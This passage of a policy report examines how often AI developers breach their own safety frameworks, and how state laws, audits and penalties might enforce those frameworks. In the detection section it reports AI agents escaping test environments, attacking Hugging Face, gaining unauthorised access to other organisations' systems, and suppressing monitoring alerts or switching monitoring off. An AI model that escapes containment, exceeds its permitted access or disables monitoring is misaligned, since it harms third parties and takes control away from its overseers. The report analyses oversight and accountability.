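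Anthropic gave two main reasons. It concluded that its policy had not led competitors to adopt similar ones, as it had hoped, and that the political climate in Washington was against regulation. It also argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

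Futurism called this a spurious justification. Its writer granted that Anthropic can't control its competitors but saw no reason for it to stop leading by example, since political climates change and demands for safety will probably grow. Anthropic and Futurism disagree about whether one company's pause would influence anyone else. Pausing would mainly make Anthropic fall behind unless it persuaded a competitor or a legislature to act, in which case the pledge was valuable even though Anthropic might never have had to carry it out. Nobody has tested this, because Anthropic dropped the pledge before it ever led to a pause.

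The timing of the new policy also drew suspicion, because in the same week the US defence secretary threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic relaxed its limits on military use of its models. Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between the threat and the policy. Anthropic was still refusing to drop its objections to AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, which makes it less likely that the policy was simply a concession to the Pentagon.

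Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason for abandoning it. According to Gallagher, he said the policy had put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding otherwise could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgments.

The pollution auditors in Gujarat were under similar pressure, and they reported readings just under the limit. By removing the pause, Anthropic may have made it easier for its staff to report a dangerous capability honestly, but it also removed the most important consequence such a report was supposed to have. The Gujarat reform suggests another remedy, which is to keep the consequence and have someone who doesn't depend on the result do the measuring.

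Anthropic withdrew the commitment openly and gave its reasons, though Kaplan denied that the company had made a U-turn.

Anthropic had already limited how much of its policy the law could enforce. Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy that law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic could change more freely.

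This step made the later withdrawal easier, although it withdrew no promise itself. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the thinner document, because the company designed it to be easy to follow. She writes for a critic of the industry, and a company might also want a short legal document because regulators can punish it for an ambiguous sentence. OpenAI now has two documents as well. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding when it accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex in February. In May, OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its policy under the California law, so a later breach of the Preparedness Framework alone might have no legal consequence.

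### How breaches come to light

Most of the allegations about particular releases began with something the company had published. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's system cards with its frameworks and xAI's honesty score with its threshold. It noticed the Deep Think update because Google had announced a much higher benchmark score. Checking published material in this way can reveal a missing document or a broken numerical limit, but not a badly run test if the company's description makes it look sound.

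Companies that publish more are easier to accuse of breaches. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the weakness in its monitoring and its doubts about the wording of its framework, and within five days it was responding to an accusation in the press. If it had left out those disclosures, the case against it would have been much weaker, even though its conduct would have been the same. The hospital units that spoke openly about drug errors had the same disadvantage. Companies that fear bad publicity may conclude that they should write shorter system cards.

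Incidents are harder to find in documents because the company itself may not know about them. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents (models that act on their own) had escaped the test environment.

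Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems from April 2026, but the company found out only when it reviewed its logs in July. Because a company can report only what it has looked for, Anthropic could have honestly told an inspector in June that no such incident had occurred.

OpenAI's own reviews have found more incidents. In September it disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of several US government bodies, including the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The state's complaint says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. It isn't clear how many of these incidents broke a written commitment. Outsiders could have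 learned little from public reports, which covered only a few of them.

Even a diligent review depends on intact records. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press. An offender in the other industries might hide evidence from an inspector, but an AI system may also be able to hide it from the company inspecting it, so even an honest company could undercount its breaches.

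Anthropic has also disclosed lapses in following its own policy, the only breaches in this group that a company has admitted. The table lists breaches separately from incidents because a company can admit that its model hacked someone and still deny that it broke its framework.

| Case | Commitment in question | Company's position | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's framework, 2025 | Publish by the February summit | Published a draft in February and a fuller version in August | Late, if the draft doesn't count |
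| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | Don't deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK | The rule doesn't cover a coding model | Disputed |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Misalignment safeguards for a model rated High | Required only with long-range autonomy | Disputed |
| Google's Deep Think update, February 2026 | Evaluate after a material increase in performance | Existing evaluations applied, and it ran more | Disputed |
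| OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Misalignment safeguards; halt development at Critical | No direct answer on the rating | Incident admitted, breach alleged |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Assess models by risk tier | Confident that it complied with the law | Disputed |
| Unauthorised access by Anthropic's models, from April 2026 | Depends on the policy in force | Disclosed after a review of its logs | Incident admitted |
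| Anthropic's lapses in following its own policy | Various procedures | Disclosed them itself | Admitted |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, February 2026 | Stop training if it can't ensure safety | A pause by one company could make the world less safe | Withdrawn |

### Why these cases don't give a breach rate

Nobody has a list of all the commitments that fell due, so the breach rate can't be calculated. Six of the table's rows contain an alleged or possible breach that the company hasn't admitted. If all six were real and developers had faced 60 occasions to keep or break a commitment, the rate would be 10%. With 600 occasions, it would be 1%. Neither number is obviously wrong, since a single release can trigger dozens of testing, security and reporting duties.

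A list of breaches would be hard to draw up because the commitments are so vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and many elements were missing or under-specified. When a duty applies only "where appropriate and practicable", the company decides whether it applies.

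Counting the breaches themselves raises the same difficulty. OpenAI assigned no risk tiers in three releases. This is one breach if the unit is the decision not to use tiers, three if it is the release, and nine if each of the three categories with defined tiers is counted separately in each release. The choice of unit could therefore change OpenAI's total more than a change in its conduct would.

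The cases are also a poor sample for estimating how often companies breach their frameworks, because most of the allegations come from one watchdog, the Midas Project. A watchdog has reason to publicise suspected failures and little reason to announce that a routine release complied with every rule. The allegations and the withdrawal in the table concern only OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The other eight developers on METR's list of published frameworks may have kept their promises, or they may have received less attention because they are less prominent or publish less.

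Many duties leave no public evidence for even a diligent watchdog to check. Outsiders can't see, for example, whether a company's internal use of a model was "large-scale", or how hard its testers tried to bring out a dangerous ability. A breach of such a duty would normally become public only through a leak, a lawsuit or the company's own statement.

Under these frameworks, the company itself would usually have to confirm a breach. Apart from the lapses Anthropic disclosed, no responsible body has upheld any case, so the recorded rate for the disputed allegations is zero, though the true rate may be higher. Even if a future ruling found that the Hugging Face attack involved a breach, it would confirm only a case that became known because the victim noticed.

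## How far the evidence applies to AI safety frameworks

Nobody can yet calculate how often AI developers break their safety frameworks, so any estimate has to rely on evidence from industries with longer records. Whether this is reasonable depends on how closely those industries' self-enforced commitments resemble AI safety frameworks.

| | College sport | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators | AI developers |
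|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | Member universities together | The trade association | Operators together, alongside federal rules | Each developer for itself |
| Who can change it | The members together | The association | Operators together; the regulator for federal rules | The developer alone |
| Who can see a breach | Coaches, players, compliance staff, sometimes rivals | Mostly the company, though emissions go into a federal database | Visiting peers and federal inspectors | Staff and invited evaluators; outsiders see mainly what the developer publishes |
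| Who is harmed | Rival teams and athletes | People near the plants, and other companies' reputations | People near the plant, and other operators, who share the cost of an accident | Users, third parties such as Hugging Face and, at worst, the public at large |
| Penalty compared with gain | Slight for minor breaches, years of probation for serious ones | Almost no penalty for saving on pollution control | Dearer insurance or a shutdown, probably more than most breaches would save | Up to $1 million per violation in California, while an earlier release may be worth far more |

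AI developers most resemble the chemical companies of the 1990s, which knew more about their own breaches than anyone else did and faced little penalty for them. But a developer can also change its rules without asking anyone, whereas a university that dislikes the limit on phone calls to recruits has to persuade other universities to drop it.

The nuclear industry is a poor comparison for AI because its operators help pay for one another's accidents. OpenAI's competitors paid nothing when its models attacked Hugging Face. They may still face regulation as a result, since a bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Congress in September 2026 urging it to regulate large AI developers, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The chemical industry faced a similar threat after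 Bhopal, but for most of the next decade its members could neglect their codes at little risk.

### What carries over

Becker's condition for compliance, which compares the gain from a breach with the expected penalty, is not specific to one industry. A developer that delays a model to finish its safety tests may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Gallagher cites the commentators Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient. They reasoned that investors who fund billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. That fits the prediction, though Anthropic blamed its competitors and the political climate, not its investors.

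Outsiders also depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. The California Attorney General has tried subpoenas, but complains that OpenAI answered them with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

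Much of the relevant conduct is also as hard to detect as doping. The studies of athletes, hospitals and pollution auditors all found far more cases than the official records contained, and AI companies' records are likely to be incomplete for the same reasons. The studies don't show how large the gap would be at AI companies, because it ranged from about threefold to nearly a hundredfold among them.

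### Where AI developers differ

Only about a dozen developers have published frameworks. An average from thousands of chemical plants is a weak guide to such a small group, in which one company's conduct can move the breach rate by eight percentage points. Having so few developers may also make it easier for them to police one another, since each has a large stake in the industry's reputation, though they compete more fiercely than nuclear operators do.

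Reporters, watchdogs and several state attorneys general now study AI developers closely. That should raise the chance of detecting broken commitments, as scrutiny after Enron raised the chance of detecting fraud at Arthur Andersen's clients. However, the new auditors at those clients could inspect their financial records, while most people who study AI developers can only read what the companies publish.

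Employees may be a better source. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, forbids developers from retaliating against staff who report a violation of the law to the attorney general. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it. Anonymity could matter a great deal, since drug company employees complained about medicines marketing in the UK, where their names stayed secret, but not in Sweden.

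The Californian protection, though, covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a skipped test may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Late amendments also removed contractors, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of reports from covered employees, which may give a first idea of how many breaches staff know about.

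Frameworks also contain far fewer trivial rules than college sport does. An average Division I school has six minor cases a year, but most concern matters such as phone calls, so they are not a reason to expect six breaches a year from an AI developer. The rate of serious cases, 3% to 5% of schools a year, is a closer comparison, but it includes only cases that investigators confirmed.

The most important difference from the other industries is that an AI developer can rewrite a rule it would otherwise break. This should make breaches rarer and withdrawals more common, so the other industries' breach rates could overstate how often developers will break their commitments, even though the public is no safer. SB 53 only partly addresses this. A large developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but until it does, outsiders could be comparing its conduct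 with a text it no longer uses. Anthropic's earlier promise to publish changes before they took effect was stricter than the law.

### An illustration with 30 duties

Suppose a framework contains 30 duties that fall due at every release, a developer releases five models, and each duty has a 2% chance of a breach each time. These figures are purely illustrative, and no study supports 2% for AI developers. There are 150 occasions for a breach, so if they are independent, the chance of at least one is

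1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

The developer would almost certainly break at least one promise, even though it would keep 98% of them. If the chance of breaking each promise were 0.2%, the chance of breaking at least one would be only 26%.

Breaches at the same release are unlikely to be independent. A rushed launch may lead staff to shorten several tests, and a single misread clause may affect every duty that depends on it. In the table, the average breach rate stays at 2% per duty and only the degree of clustering changes.

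| How breaches cluster | Chance of at least one breach | Average number of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Every duty is independent | 95% | 3 |
| One release in ten is rushed, and each of its duties has a 20% chance of a breach | 41% | 3 |
| All 30 duties at a release are kept or broken together | 10% | 3 |

In the last row, nine in ten developers break no promises, and the tenth breaks at least 30. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many developers have broken a promise unless breaches are close to independent. Clustering also makes one breach stronger evidence of others. In the first row, a late document is only weak evidence of other breaches at the same release. In the second row, it means the developer has probably broken about six other duties at that release, so an investigator should look for them.

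Duties also differ in severity. Suppose 27 of the 30 concern paperwork and three guard against serious harm. The chance of breaking at least one of the serious duties over five releases is 26%, again assuming that each duty has an independent 2% chance of being broken at each release. A developer might take more care over those three duties and reduce the chance to 0.5% each, which would lower the total to 7%. Or it might take less care, because these duties cost the most to keep. At 10% each, the total would be 79%. If a list of confirmed breaches mixed the two kinds, it would consist mostly of paperwork breaches when the developer took more care over the serious duties. If the developer took less care, a reader of the list might wrongly conclude that the serious duties were safe.

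A clean public record is also weak evidence that a developer has kept its commitments. Hospital reporting systems captured 14% of harm. If outsiders learned of the same share of breaches, about two-thirds of developers in the independent case would have no known breach after five releases, although nearly all of them would have committed at least one.

### What now stands behind the frameworks

Recent laws and pledges take some of the four jobs (writing rules, detecting breaches, judging them and punishing them) from AI developers.

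| Arrangement | When it applies | Jobs it takes from the company | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Judging and punishing | Writing, and most detecting |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Judging and punishing; a state office can add reporting rules | Most writing and detecting |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Judging, punishing and part of detecting | Writing, and choosing the auditor |
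| EU code of practice | For developers that sign | Judging and punishing | Whether to sign, and much of the writing |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | None by law; part of detecting if companies follow it | The rest |
| Pledges to embed outside evaluators | Made in September 2026 | Part of detecting, while the company allows it | The rest |

SB 53 applies in full to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework, follow it, and report on its risk assessments when it releases a model. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's emergency office a summary of risks from its internal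 use of models. The act creates no inspectors, and it exempts these summaries, along with incident and employee reports, from public records requests. The public may therefore not hear of a breach that officials know about unless it appears in a published document.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The report also concludes that California needs to strengthen the bodies that evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

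The Hugging Face attack exposed the second weakness within a year. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic damage. Deception by a model counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the July hack, which its author, Scott Wiener, called a mistake. Amendments had narrowed an earlier draft by limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

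OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53. In August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's request that the state's framework "be amended to expand safeguards". A stricter rule for everyone would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than a stricter promise of its own, because its competitors would have to follow the rule too.

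New York's RAISE Act requires much the same of developers as California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can issue regulations, including further reporting requirements. California would need a new law to add such requirements. Developers in New York can be fined up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

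The EU's code of practice places similar obligations on developers that sign it, as Gallagher notes. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, so a company that signs does not make the final decision on whether it has complied.

President Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break a commitment but face no legal penalty. It is more like Responsible Care in its later years, when members agreed to outside certification, than like a law.

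Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work inside a company can see tests that the company leaves out of its published system cards. The value of this access depends on who picks the evaluators and whether they can publish findings that the company dislikes.

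### The $1 million cap

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, about the rate that Gallagher gives for Anthropic in early 2026, before much further growth. Finishing a required set of tests would delay a model by two weeks and cost the company 1% of its revenue for those two weeks, so skipping the tests would be worth about $7.7 million. A $1 million penalty would not meet Becker's condition (p × f ≥ G) even if detection were certain. If the chance of a penalty were 20%, the penalty would have to be about $38 million.

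Prosecutors might count more than one violation. If they counted each of OpenAI's three releases without risk tiers, the maximum penalty for that conduct would be $3 million, or more if they also counted each risk category separately. To reach $38 million, the state would have to prove 39 separate violations and win the maximum penalty for each, even though the law ties the penalty to severity.

Penalties in several states would help only a little. From 2028, if California, New York and Illinois all punished the same breach, the combined penalties would be at most $3 million for a first offence and $7 million for a repeat offence. California does not raise its maximum for repeat offences.

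SB 53 works better for duties that are cheap to meet. If publishing a risk rating takes $100,000 of staff time, a company that skips it saves nothing on average when it faces a 10% chance of a $1 million fine. The law may therefore improve companies' paperwork more than it changes their decisions about when to release a model. Similarly, American companies that reported their own environmental violations disclosed mostly paperwork failures.

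Legislators considered much larger penalties. SB 53's own cap was $10 million before the final amendments, and New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. Even a $10 million fine would not deter the two-week shortcut at a 20% chance of punishment. SB 53's predecessor, which California's governor vetoed, might have deterred it. That bill would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that required $500 million of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $50 million, or an average of $10 million at a 20% chance of punishment.

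Fines are only part of what a company risks. California's suit against OpenAI seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the fines would total $400,000. But the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. A court order to test more slowly could cost far more than the fines. Customers or legislators might also react, though companies that missed their emissions targets suffered no measurable loss in share price.

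### Outside audits from 2028

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. Every year, an auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which requires the developer to follow its own framework. The auditor must explain any material departures and examine the developer's internal controls. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

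Calculating a breach rate requires knowing which promises a company kept as well as which it broke. Watchdogs' allegations can't provide this information, but an auditor who checks every duty would record both. The first figures would still need careful interpretation, because a count of "material" departures excludes small ones and redactions may hide important ones.

The rules on independence are weaker than those that made auditors honest in Gujarat. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still hires and pays the auditor, so a firm known for harsh reports could lose clients without anyone breaking these rules. A state could fairly easily copy Gujarat's random assignment of auditors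 and its central fund for paying them. Repeating a sample of safety tests would be harder, because a second team would also need access to the model and the skill to test it.

There may also be few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins warn that financial auditors may lack technical knowledge and that AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. People in this field also change employers often. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California emergency office that receives developers' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient, and a ban on financial interests doesn't remove it.

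An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted law does not require audits. Some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. Those audits would test the models, whereas the Illinois audit checks whether the company followed its rules.

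### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Anthropic kept its detailed safety policy voluntary and wrote a less detailed document to satisfy SB 53, and OpenAI also named a separate document as its policy under the law. Gallagher concludes that the rules companies write for themselves will converge on the weakest ones.

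The fine alone can't explain this. A developer with a 2% chance of accidentally breaching a duty at each of five releases would commit 0.1 breaches on average. If each breach had a 20% chance of drawing the maximum penalty, the expected fines would total $20,000. A company with billions in revenue would be unlikely to rewrite its policy to save that much. A cap too low to deter a profitable breach is also too low to deter a company from making a promise it intends to keep. Fear of bad publicity, or of other lawsuits that cite a confirmed breach, is a more plausible reason for caution.

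Putting its promises in a voluntary document gives a company only limited protection from the law. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. California's suit also rests partly on OpenAI's public assurances about its testing. A company can escape these rules by openly withdrawing a promise, but not by leaving it on its website and ignoring it.

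The timing also raises doubts about how much enforcement mattered. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, the pledge was in its voluntary policy and SB 53 didn't enforce it. Competition may weaken promises whether or not they are legally binding. To separate the effects of competition and enforcement, researchers would need to compare how developers changed legally binding and voluntary promises that were similarly demanding, and there are too few developers for a firm answer.

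The usual reply to the objection is that the law should set minimum standards, which no company could undercut. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including risk thresholds, security and outside assessment, but lets the developer decide what that approach is. A developer that wrote "We use third parties where we judge it useful" might satisfy the requirement on outside assessment while promising almost nothing. Responsible Care's pollution code had the same flaw, because it didn't say how much companies had to cut their pollution.

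A real minimum prevents the weakest promises but may also lower the strongest. If three developers promised 30 duties each, five promised 15 and four promised none, the total would be 165. If the law required 12 duties and every developer did only those, the total would fall to 144, though the four that had promised nothing would have 12 each. A minimum of 14 would raise the total to 168. Developers could also keep their extra promises as voluntary ones, as Anthropic partly has. So the reply holds for companies that would promise almost nothing, but a minimum can't guarantee that the most careful ones keep promising as much.

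Someone also has to write the minimum. Dean Ball, then outside the industry and since hired by OpenAI, argued that SB 53's lack of detailed standards may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know which standards are best. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write them but points to American accounting, where an expert body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Competition could bring back the problem of the lenient auditor, because developers would prefer the easiest licensed body. The government would therefore have to check each body's results. More modestly, New York's new office can raise the minimum for reporting without waiting for the legislature.

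Congress could remove the state minimums. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. An executive order in June added a voluntary government review of new frontier models. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a federal law like the March proposal could leave developers to judge and punish their own breaches again.
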